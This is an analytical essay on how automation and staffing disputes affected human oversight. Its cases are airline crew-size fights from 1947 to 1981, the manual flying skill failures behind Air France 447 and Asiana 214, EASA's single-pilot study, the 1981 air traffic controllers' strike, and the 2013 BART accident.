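High union membership alone does not explain Kongsberg, since most organised workplaces in Norway and Sweden had nothing like it. Vocational training is a better rival explanation. *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues, 1983) compared British and West German factories that used CNC. British factories tended to put programming in a planning office, while German ones more often shared it between the office and the shop floor. The study linked this to the German apprenticeship system, which gave operators, foremen and many planners a common training. Managers are more willing to let operators change a program when those operators have the background to understand it.

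Training cannot be the whole explanation either, because Lynn had experienced machinists and still locked their controls. Training seems to explain mainly whether operators had the skill to edit a program, while a strong local union helped determine whether they were allowed to. Kongsberg had both training and a strong union, so we cannot tell from that case how much each contributed.

Newer studies cover far more workplaces. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a survey of more than 20,000 establishments in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found that German establishments with works councils had less digital technology on average, but that councils encouraged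 it where many employees did physically demanding work. Both results are largely correlations, and employee representation may be more common in firms that would buy, or avoid, such equipment anyway.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) could better isolate cause and effect because a 1994 German reform stopped requiring new stock corporations to give workers a third of their board seats, while slightly older companies still had to. The seats had no detectable effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment. This makes it harder to argue that giving workers a say keeps new machines out. But sitting on a board is very different from operating a machine, and none of the three studies measured whether operators could correct the machines their employers bought.

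The Kongsberg factory trained 1,335 apprentices between 1957 and 1987, and its trade certificate helped people get industrial jobs all over Norway, according to Kongsberg's *K-tech*. The structured apprenticeship programme disappeared after a downturn in 1987. Norwegian workers still had their legal right to take part in designing control systems, but Kongsberg's leading industrial companies did not set up a joint replacement for the programme until 2008.

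## Airline cockpits from 1947: the third crew member and the skill of flying by hand

American airlines were consulting their pilots about the layout of new cockpits by the 1950s, though no law like Norway's required it. The longer fight, from 1947 to 1981, was over the crew complement, meaning how many people had to be in the cockpit and what qualifications each needed. It ended with two pilots on most new airliners. After that, the question was whether those two could still fly the aircraft by hand when the automation stopped.

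### Who should sit in the third seat

The first flight engineers in airline service were mechanics. Pan American carried them on its flying boats in the 1930s to make repairs in flight or at remote stations. On domestic routes two pilots usually flew without an engineer, and the Douglas DC-6 entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After a series of accidents to large four-engine aircraft, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, held hearings that October. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, asked for a third crew member, arguing that heavier traffic, constant radio work and more complex aircraft were tiring pilots. The airlines answered that nobody needed a mechanic on board any more. In 1948 the board required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. This history comes from a chronology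 in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

*Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) describes the engineer's work at Eastern Air Lines. The engineer watched dials and gauges for early signs of trouble, warned the captain, and told the mechanics on the ground what needed attention. Piston engines gave the engineer many tasks, such as managing cylinder temperatures, the ignition and the flaps that controlled cooling air. The engineer contributed to oversight mainly by providing information, which only the captain had the authority to act on.

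The rule did not say whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Some airlines used mechanics and others used pilots, and Cole and colleagues found both equally safe on piston aircraft. As the first jets approached, two unions fought over the choice. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted every engineer to hold a mechanic's licence, while ALPA wanted everyone in a jet cockpit to be a pilot. Each union's requirement would have tended to reserve the seat for its own kind of member, and both warned Eastern that their members would not fly the jets on the other's terms.

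The board sided with the pilots on jets. Jets had eliminated many of the engineer's tasks and moved others to the pilots' panel, and when a system failed, the crew would switch to a spare instead of repairing it. The board expected pilots to need someone who could help with navigation, fuel planning and lookout, and land the aircraft in an emergency. It recommended that Eastern pay for its engineers' pilot training and protect their seniority. No American airline had yet flown a jet, so all of this was a forecast. The best evidence for it was that the Air Force already flew large jets without an engineer.

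According to *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Guthrie, Hanlon and Aaron, 1961), Northwest Airlines flew its DC-8 jets from July 1960 with three pilots and an engineer from the machinists' union. The union and the company could not agree on the engineers' pay for jets, and in October the engineers refused to fly them, which grounded the DC-8s. In mid-November Northwest began training pilots for the flight engineer's certificate. The jets returned to service on 31 December with three pilots and no one from the machinists' union, and some of them kept flying when the engineers went on strike on the rest of the fleet in January.

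The engineers' refusal probably made them lose the seat sooner, because it gave Northwest a reason to find out that it could train replacements in about six weeks. Guthrie and colleagues saw no evidence that the flights had become less safe. They also thought a mechanic's training probably had some value on a jet. A few months of ordinary flying could not show how much that training would matter in a rare failure.

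Giving the third seat to pilots let a new pilot watch two experienced ones at work, much as railway firemen had learned beside engineers. Neither union stressed this advantage. The seat was becoming a junior job, and three airlines paid their pilot-qualified engineers less because, as Cole and colleagues noted, these engineers were training for careers as pilots.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the new safety regulator, replaced the weight limit with a workload test. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. ALPA then fought over the 737's crew size one airline at a time. An arbitration panel decided on three crew members for United in 1970. The next year an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two, because it flew in light traffic and good weather. Pilots at Wien struck in 1977 when the company removed the third crew member,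 and a presidential board settled the dispute two years later by getting both sides to accept a crew of two. By then United and Western were the only American airlines still flying the 737 with three.

### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. ALPA objected and planned a national stoppage, but called it off when President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, and agreed to accept its conclusions. The three members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days to say whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and whether approving such aircraft was lawful. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and borrowed specialists from NASA and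 the Air Force.

ALPA and the flight engineers' union were now on the same side. They argued that a third person gave an extra margin when work piled up unpredictably, though they did not generally claim that two-person crews were unsafe. They also argued that automation was less reliable than its makers said and could add to the work. They wanted a third person to watch for other aircraft and to help if a pilot collapsed. They criticised the FAA's tests, which had measured physical tasks better than mental effort, had used test pilots rather than ordinary airline pilots, and had never compared crews of two and three in a full simulation. ALPA conceded that a third person might one day be unnecessary.

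The manufacturers and airlines, supported by a fair number of pilots, pointed to the safety record of the two-pilot jets already in service. They said that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others, and had a poor view out of the cockpit. They argued that two people coordinated better and checked each other more closely. They also saw the risk of illness as a reason to prefer two pilots, because if a flight engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel, whereas in a two-pilot cockpit the remaining pilot could reach everything.

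McLucas and colleagues declined to attribute either side's argument to money, since both sides had economic interests and neither would gain from crashes. They noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to, which is a reason for caution about testimony from either side, including from the experienced pilots one would most want to ask.

### Accidents per departure and per hour

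The task force collected its own data on 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. The rates were as follows.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
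| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Per departure, the crew-related rate was 18 percent higher with three crew members than with two. Per flight hour, it was 65 percent higher with two. Both comparisons use the same accidents, and the ranking reverses because the three-person crews flew longer trips. Dividing a rate per departure by the matching rate per hour gives the average number of hours in a flight:

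- two crew: 1.46 / 1.58 ≈ 0.92 hours, or about 55 minutes;
- three crew: 1.73 / 0.96 ≈ 1.80 hours, or about 1 hour 48 minutes.

Three-crew aircraft flew almost twice as many hours per departure as two-crew aircraft, so counting by the hour more than cancels an 18 percent disadvantage.

The task force preferred to count departures rather than flight hours, because most accidents happen near airports, and a long cruise adds many hours but little danger. Departures are the better choice for studying errors in take-off and landing, which made up most of the crew-related accidents, but they would be less suitable for judging how useful a third person is during a long night over the ocean.

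Neither difference in crew-related accidents was statistically significant by the task force's test. The only significant result was for all accidents per departure, where three-person crews did worse, mostly because of turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on the Boeing 747. The totals and rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With numbers that small, a rough calculation shows that the true two-person rate per departure could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40 percent above it. By the same calculation, the difference per hour is borderline significant, so "no difference" is a little less secure than the report suggests.

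The main problem was that the two groups were flying different aircraft, which a larger number of accidents would not have solved. The two-crew group consisted of short-range jets, while the other included the 747 and older long-range types. The task force also compared two-crew and three-crew flights of the 737, and again found no significant difference. It then reviewed the files on the 74 crew-related accidents to see whether another crew member would have helped. The files described what had happened but not why, and no investigators had considered the size of the crew.

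The best evidence for the third crew member came from a NASA system that let pilots and controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. The task force looked at reports from three-person crews who had noticed another aircraft in time to take evasive action. In 37 percent of these cases, the third crew member saw it first. If all three had been equally likely to see it first, the figure would have been about 33 percent, so the engineers were evidently keeping a useful lookout despite their poor view. But this does not show that the pilots would have missed the other aircraft, since they may often have seen it a moment later. Reporting was also voluntary, and nobody checked the reports.

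Reports to the same system suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often, but the task force could establish crew size in only 86 of the 149 reports from two-engine aircraft and had to estimate the rest. Three-person crews had many more officially reported near collisions per departure (25.17 against 15.09 per million) but slightly fewer per hour (15.19 against 16.02), the same reversal as in the accident figures.

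In July 1981 McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that the FAA had been right about the DC-9-80 and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The accident data alone don't establish this, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The conclusion is easier to defend as a judgement about who bore the burden of proof. Two-person crews had by then made more than 19 million departures in American jets, with a record no worse than that of larger crews, and the unions could not show what a third crew member would add.

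### What the unions' challenge gained

ALPA failed to keep the third crew member but got several other things it had asked for. The task force advised the FAA to add ordinary airline pilots to its certification teams, improve the way pilots rated their workload in test flights, and make more use of simulators. It also recommended testing combinations of broken equipment when deciding crew size. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, and pilots had complained that these sometimes included the automation that was supposed to replace the third crew member.

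The task force also wanted crews of any size protected from company radio calls, cabin problems and idle conversation at critical moments. It called for training crews to recognise when a colleague was quietly becoming ill, and for rapid work on collision-avoidance equipment, which Congress later made compulsory on airliners. It recommended that copilots hold the same class of licence as captains, a rule the United States adopted in 2013. These measures deal with skill and information, so they probably did more for oversight than an arbitrator's award of a third crew member on one airline's 737s.

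The task force did not consider where junior pilots would learn once the third seat was gone. As airlines retired their older jets, new pilots went straight into the copilot's seat. By about 1990 even the newest long-range Boeing 747 needed only two pilots, though airlines carried extra pilots on long flights so they could take turns resting.

### Which skills last

In the new cockpits, a computer could follow the planned route from soon after take-off until shortly before landing. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this had affected pilots' abilities. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and periodically asked them what they were thinking about.

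The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the moving map, some lost track of their position or the next step in the route, and some did not recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

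The study tested only sixteen pilots. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them, so they could measure how well the pilots performed but not how much they had declined. The link with wandering thoughts could also run the other way, if pilots with a weaker grasp of navigation find it harder to stay interested in it. The pattern still matters for training, because an hour of steering by hand while the computer works out the route would mainly exercise the skill that had lasted.

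### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots, so one could sleep while the other two flew. A few minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were correct again within about a minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

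France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. It also criticised the first handoff, from the captain to the copilots, because he had left without clearly dividing the work between them. The stall warning was confusing too, because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crew had enough people and full authority, but lacked the practice and understanding to use them.

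The handoff on Asiana Flight 214 was harder to notice. On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, and the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. He was too high and chose an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then switched the autopilot off and pulled back the thrust. This left the automatic throttle on but no longer controlling the speed, though he thought it still was. The speed fell to about 103 knots instead of the 137 it should have been. The crew reacted too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the sea wall, and three passengers died.

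In its 2014 report, the NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to watch the airspeed. It also faulted the system's complexity and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained it. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the investigators thought the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power if his training had included more flying by hand. Three pilots were in the cockpit, including an instructor and, in the observer's seat, a relief copilot who had warned earlier in the approach that they were descending too fast. Although ALPA could fairly have said in 1981 that an observer is not the same as a flight engineer with assigned duties, having a third qualified person watching did not prevent the crash.

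The two accidents show two ways a takeover can fail. In one, control passed suddenly from the machine to people who did not understand the situation. In the other, the pilot did not know that he had taken over. The accidents don't show that hand-flying had declined across the industry, since investigators study the flights that went wrong.

### Rules on manual practice

Regulators began by giving advice. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, citing an increase in handling errors, and its European counterpart issued similar advice that April. In September a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. One of the group's three chairs, David McKenney, represented ALPA. The group recommended that airlines make sure pilots kept the knowledge and handling skills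 for manual flight. The union and the airlines could largely agree on this, although they had disagreed about the third seat.

Two months later the FAA made part of the advice compulsory. American airline pilots now have to use a simulator to practise recovering from stalls, dealing with unreliable airspeed, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. Simulator practice matters most for the situation the Air France crew faced, because everyday flights give pilots almost no chance to learn how the aircraft handles at cruising height. Aircraft fly close above one another there, so pilots normally leave the autopilot to hold the altitude.

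The rule sets no minimum amount of hand-flying on real flights. In 2016 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed even to find out how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA issued fuller guidance on keeping up manual skills in 2022, but again only as advice. An airline that follows it accepts slightly less precise flying and more work for the second pilot, in return for skills that may not be needed for years. Casner and colleagues' results also suggest that a pilot could do plenty of hand-flying while rarely having to work out a route or question an instrument.

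### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since proposed having fewer than two pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, so a long flight that now carries three or four pilots might need only two. Full single-pilot operations might follow later. Michael O'Leary, the head of Ryanair, has said he would like a single pilot to fly the airline's Boeing 737s, according to FLYER.

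Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new equipment could make up for the missing pilot by reducing workload, detecting illness and linking the cockpit to help on the ground. Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under current European guidance, one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes. The proposal would extend the time alone to between two and two and a half hours, with the other pilot away from the cockpit.

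The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two simulators, including an Airbus A350 simulator that EASA says they used in Munich in September 2024. They found several problems with the idea.

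People do not think clearly just after waking, and earlier research suggests that the effect can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, pilots were supposed to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes after waking. Most found this hard to obey, and some called it unrealistic, especially for a captain in an emergency. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again after one of them had been asleep. The Air France captain was in much the same position when he returned to a cockpit where the crisis had already begun.

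A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot came back. In an earlier simulator study, when a pilot fell ill, a colleague in the next seat noticed in about 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no sensor system as reliable, particularly for detecting that a pilot is confused but still conscious. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours, which is about how long a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in.

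Some results were more favourable to the idea. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flight. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and there were few participants. The researchers also could not judge how well the manufacturers' planned equipment would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details of it. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not expect any savings either, unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

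Pilots' unions had opposed the plans from the start. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argued that commercial pressure on the design and approval of the Boeing 737 MAX had led to wrong and possibly fatal decisions, and that regulators must keep their distance from manufacturers. After the study came out, the association welcomed the findings but warned that the motives behind the plans remained. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports this and adds that Airbus acknowledged the study's conclusions.

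The dispute has since widened beyond pilots. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined a campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the campaign includes cabin crew, air traffic controllers, engineers and ground staff. The campaign page, ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and predicts that employers would cut staff in the cabin and the control tower next. ITF may be right about employers' motives, but those motives don't establish whether flying with one pilot would be safe.

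The unions are in a stronger position than they were in 1981, mainly because the burden of proof now falls on those who want the smaller crew. The task force allowed two-person crews because it found no demonstrated difference in safety between two crew members and three. EASA kept the two-pilot requirement because nobody had demonstrated that flying with one would be as safe. There is good reason to treat the cases differently, since two-pilot jets had years of airline service by 1981, while no airline has routinely flown large passenger jets with a single pilot in the cruise. Going from two to one also removes the last person who can check the pilot or take over at once.

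In late 2026 European rules still require two pilots on every passenger jet. EASA has paused its research on single-pilot operations but has not ruled them out for good, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that eases the workload and monitors whether pilots are alert and well, and to introduce it on normal two-pilot flights. EASA would consider smaller crews only if experience on those flights showed a safety benefit. This order is cautious, but the evidence will come from cockpits where a second pilot is still catching mistakes, some of which nobody will record. The equipment could therefore look better than it would be with one pilot. Bainbridge had a similar concern about early automated plants, which she feared were relying on the skills of their former manual operators.

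## Air traffic control in 1981 and BART in 2013: when the skilled operators were gone

In August 1981, about two-thirds of American air traffic controllers went on strike, and the government fired most of them. The radar and computers stayed the same, so the strike tested how much the system depended on experienced controllers. In October 2013, a strike at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, took the regular operators off trains that a computer normally drove. Neither strike was mainly about automation, but both forced other workers to take over, and two people died during the changeover at BART.

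### The walkout

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. By 1981 computers labelled each aircraft on the controller's radar screen with its identity and altitude, and passed its flight plan from controller to controller as it moved through their airspace. The controller still decided which aircraft should turn, climb or wait, and told the pilots by radio. *Technology as Strikebreaker* (Hamlin, 1985) notes that experts already called these computers "dangerously obsolete".

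The controllers' union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted a $10,000 pay rise, a shorter working week and better retirement terms. Federal law barred its members from striking. According to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers walked out on 3 August. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired the more than 11,000 who stayed out.

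The FAA had prepared for this. It put supervisors and military controllers to work beside the controllers who had not joined the strike, and it used a computerised "flow control" system to spread flights more evenly across the day. Flow control reduced the controllers' workload but did not replace their judgement. Airlines disliked it because passengers wanted to travel in the morning and evening peaks. In the first weeks, air traffic control could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike.

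NTSB investigators interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors that August and September. They concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure in order to keep aircraft moving. In October, however, NTSB (1981) raised concerns about fatigue and stress from longer hours and heavier workloads. The Flight Safety Foundation, which the FAA had asked for an independent assessment, judged the system as safe as before the strike but said the FAA had to keep limiting traffic until it had enough qualified staff.

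The handoff probably went well at first because most of the people who took over already knew the work. Supervisors had generally been controllers themselves. Morale was also high among those who had stayed. But the military controllers had to return to their own jobs, and controlling traffic took the supervisors away from their usual duties.

### Rebuilding the workforce

The number of fully qualified controllers, those certified to work every position in their area, fell from 13,205 to about 3,400 after the 1981 strike and was 8,315 in September 1985. These figures come from *Aviation Safety* (1986), a study by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. By 1985 the FAA had met its target for total controllers, but about a third were still in training, compared with a fifth before the strike.

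Before 1981 a controller took four or five years to qualify fully. The government waived some promotion rules and roughly halved that time, but only about half of the recruits passed both the FAA's academy and the training at their first workplace, compared with the nearly two-thirds the FAA had expected. There were also too few experienced controllers, and they had to teach while handling traffic. NTSB investigators reported in December 1982 that some facilities had controllers training others on a position immediately after being certified on it themselves. One controller who answered GAO's survey had been fully qualified for eight months, was already training a second student, and felt they had "no business" doing so.

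About half the controllers and supervisors in the survey thought recruits got too little training before they began learning on the job. They also said on-the-job training badly covered four subjects that controllers need when something has gone wrong: backup systems, emergency procedures, holding patterns and traffic in bad weather. Managers at the same facilities rated the training adequate to excellent.

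By the first half of 1985, traffic at the 74 major facilities GAO studied was just over 7 percent higher than in the first half of 1981, while the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen from 8,176 to 4,676. Traffic per fully qualified controller therefore rose by almost 90 percent (1.07 × 8,176 / 4,676 ≈ 1.87). This overstates the extra work because trainees handled some of the traffic, but even counting trainees as full controllers, the increase was nearly 40 percent.

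The FAA lost access to the skill of 11,000 controllers when they were dismissed in August 1981. Their skill had not yet decayed, so rehiring them could at first have reversed the loss. Members of Congress proposed taking back at least 500 a year in 1986 and 1987, but a general ban on rehiring the strikers lasted until 1993. By then, even those who wanted to return had been away from a radar screen for twelve years.

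### How light traffic hid the loss

A controller watching six aircraft can work more slowly than one watching twelve. The restrictions on traffic were therefore a sensible precaution, but they also made it hard to tell from the first months how the new workforce would cope with a full load. In 1983 NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43* warned about this. Traffic had returned to roughly its pre-strike level with about half the pre-strike workforce, and many of the newly qualified controllers had trained in lighter traffic. The NTSB told the FAA not to assume that its method of raising traffic so far would be safe for the last part of the increase.

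The FAA could cite a good safety record. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike*, a 1983 study, compared weekly counts of controllers' errors from January 1980 to July 1982 and found fewer errors for a given amount of traffic after the strike. The NTSB also found no significant number of accidents caused by air traffic control, but its investigators did not trust the error counts. When they checked radar and voice recordings, they found several unreported cases of aircraft flying too close together.

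Controllers were expected to report their own or a colleague's errors, and a report usually led to discipline. The staff shortage weakened the FAA's other ways of finding out how the shortage was affecting safety. Supervisors who might have noticed errors were busy directing aircraft. Computers could have recorded errors too, but only 46 percent of the suitably equipped terminal facilities were saving their radar data, because many of the specialists who set up the recordings were also directing aircraft.

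None of this proves that errors increased. Controllers had also failed to report errors before the strike, and the NTSB did not estimate how many went unreported in either period. The NTSB judged that the system had operated safely but with a smaller margin than it considered desirable.

Opinions about workload in GAO's later survey varied considerably by job. Among controllers who worked with radar, 70 percent thought they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38 percent of their controllers, and facility managers thought it was true of 4 percent. Controllers had an interest in getting more staff, while managers had an interest in appearing to cope. Most people in all three groups still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better. Stronger evidence comes from the Flight Safety Foundation, which found no loss of safety in its first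 assessment but concluded, after reviewing GAO's evidence, that the system was no longer as safe as before the strike. GAO recommended restricting traffic again until there were enough qualified controllers.

The strongest counterargument is that aircraft collisions did not surge in 1981 or later. This is good evidence that a much smaller skilled staff can run such a system for a time if someone limits the load. It may also mean the FAA was right that it had employed more controllers than it needed. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, which are so rare that years can pass before one tests the newest staff.

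### The automation programme

The FAA hoped that new computers would let it manage permanently with fewer controllers. GAO's *FAA's Advanced Automation System* describes a $3.2 billion plan to combine facilities, replace their equipment and automate many of the controllers' tasks, in stages starting in 1991. The old computers needed replacing anyway, so the programme was not simply a response to the strike, and it came too late to relieve the shortage of controllers at its worst.

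It soon fell behind schedule. The main contractor, IBM, began with new workstations for controllers. Within eight months, the FAA and IBM reported a delay of at least ten months in the software. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990) attributed the delay mainly to unsettled requirements and poor estimates of how long the work would take. By 1992 the expected cost of the whole system had doubled since 1983, and completion was five or six years behind schedule. Controllers were still using twenty-year-old equipment, which GAO thought reduced the margin of safety.

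The FAA cancelled or cut back most of the programme in 1994. That year GAO gave three reasons for the programme's problems: the plan was too ambitious for such complex software, the FAA had not supervised IBM closely enough, and the FAA was indecisive about some basic requirements, including the format of the electronic flight strips. Controllers used a paper strip for each flight, writing on the strips and rearranging them as traffic changed. Designing a replacement required understanding what controllers used them for. GAO did not blame the indecision on the loss of experienced controllers, and the FAA still had thousands it could have asked.

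The delay left the FAA relying on another shrinking group of skilled workers, the technicians who could maintain its old computers. NTSB (1996) called for incentives to keep these "dwindling ranks" on the job until the computers were replaced.

In 1992 GAO had welcomed, as an improvement, a demonstration facility where the FAA could learn about controllers' and technicians' concerns early. The controllers had formed a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, in 1987, and it took a growing part in later projects. In 1997 controllers who tried a new system for airport approaches objected that windows on the screen could cover aircraft. The FAA changed the design, which added to the cost and the delay. Like the printers in Sweden's UTOPIA project, the controllers could use a working screen to spot a problem that a specification had not revealed.

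The FAA involved controllers much less in the mid-2000s, during a bitter contract dispute. When it began testing new software for long-distance traffic, controllers found serious faults, including flight data attached to the wrong aircraft. The agency then worked with the union to test and correct the system, and finished installing it in 2015, more than four years late. By then it had also given the project more time and money, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the controllers. Controllers did help produce usable systems, but the earlier objections suggest that employers should expect participation to take extra time at the start.

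### BART's plan for a strike

BART's trains normally drove themselves, with an operator in the cab to watch the track, sound the horn and stop the train if necessary. The computer kept trains apart but could not protect people working on the line, so an operator with little to do for most of a trip had to be ready to protect them.

BART's contract talks broke down in October 2013 over how much freedom managers should have to change work rules. BART had been preparing managers to drive trains in case of a long strike. NBC Bay Area's *Video of 2013 Fatal BART Accident Reveals Safety Lapses* describes a confidential memo in which BART told a state regulator that it would shorten the usual 14 weeks of training. BART later said the course was four weeks in a classroom and three on the job. One of the unions sued on 7 October to stop uncertified managers from learning to run trains this way, according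 to the San Francisco Bay Guardian.

The strike began on 18 October. That day someone noticed a minor track defect north of Walnut Creek station, and on the 19th Christopher Sheppard, a BART manager, and Laurence Daniels, a consultant, went to measure it. NTSB (2013) reported that they were doing track work because of the strike, so they were substitutes, as was the person in the train's cab.

The workers entered the track under a procedure called simple approval. The control centre knew where they were, but it did not stop, slow or divert trains for them. In *Statement from Paul Oversier* (2013), BART's head of operations testified that workers had to protect themselves. One of them had to do nothing but watch for trains, and they had to be able to reach a safe place at least 15 seconds before a train at full speed could arrive. The rules prohibited simple approval where a curve blocked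 the view.

### The accident

Train 963 had four cars, no passengers and six BART employees on board. The operator was a manager in training, on his first day on the main line. His trainer was in the passenger compartment instead of beside him. In the cab video, the trainee repeatedly asks for help, and at one point the trainer complains about having to get up.

The train left Walnut Creek under computer control and reached 68 miles an hour within 28 seconds. The trainee later told investigators that he had seen the two men ahead, was not sure what they were doing, and went into the curve at full speed. The men came back into view about five seconds before the impact. He pressed what he thought was the horn, but the video shows it was a door button just above the horn. He then hit the emergency stop and shouted. The train struck the men at 1:44 p.m., 4.7 seconds after he used the stop button,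 according to KTVU's *BART responds to NTSB report on accident that killed 2 workers*.

At 68 miles an hour, a train covers about 100 feet a second, so the 15-second rule required a view of at least 1,500 feet. The men were only about 500 feet away when they came back into the trainee's view. Neither was acting as a lookout, and investigators believe they had their backs to the train until the last moment.

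It is less clear what the trainee knew beforehand. Two days after the accident, the NTSB's lead investigator said the trainee had heard a radio warning about people on the track and had sounded the horn (Dolan, *Trainee was operating BART train that struck workers, NTSB says*). The video contradicted the claim about the horn. SFist (2017), reporting on a judge's ruling four years later, says neither the trainee nor the trainer knew anyone might be there. The control centre had broadcast an alert soon after one o'clock but failed to repeat it at 1:30 as the rules required. At some point an automated message also wrongly announced that nobody was on the tracks, before a person corrected it. A BART safety trainer told the Guardian that an experienced operator might have caught the correction.

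### What the replacement staff contributed

NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2015) gave the probable cause as BART's use of simple approval, which made the workers provide their own protection. It did not name the strike or the trainee's inexperience as the cause. Simple approval probably dated from BART's opening in 1972, and the control centre granted it about 8,500 times a year. Trains had also killed workers under this procedure in 2001 and 2008, when there was no strike, so having a regular operator in the cab did not always prevent this kind of accident.

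California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates rail safety in the state, put more weight on what happened inside the train. In 2018 it fined BART $1.3 million for violations that included the trainer's phone use, his failure to supervise the trainee directly, and the failure to sound the horn. Progressive Railroading's *BART fined $1.3 million for 2013 track worker deaths* (2018) reports the commission's finding that some or all of the violations "likely contributed in some manner" to the accident. That finding is loose, because the violations also included a late investigative report, which BART wrote after the deaths. BART had argued that the curve made the accident unavoidable and that the men would have lived if they had followed the rules.

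Once the men came back into view, no operator could have stopped the train in time. A trained one would have been more likely to find the horn, which might have given the men a few seconds to jump clear. The better chance to prevent the accident came earlier, when the trainee first saw them and kept going. He had the authority to stop the train but did not know what he was looking at, and the person who might have known was in the next compartment. Replacement staffing probably made the accident more likely, though the investigators did not establish that it caused the accident.

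The timing supports the same conclusion. BART had granted roughly 40,000 simple approvals in the five years since the previous death, almost all of them while regular operators were running a full timetable. The next deaths came on the second day of a strike, when only two trains were running on the whole system. However, one accident is weak evidence, and people study this one partly because it happened during a strike.

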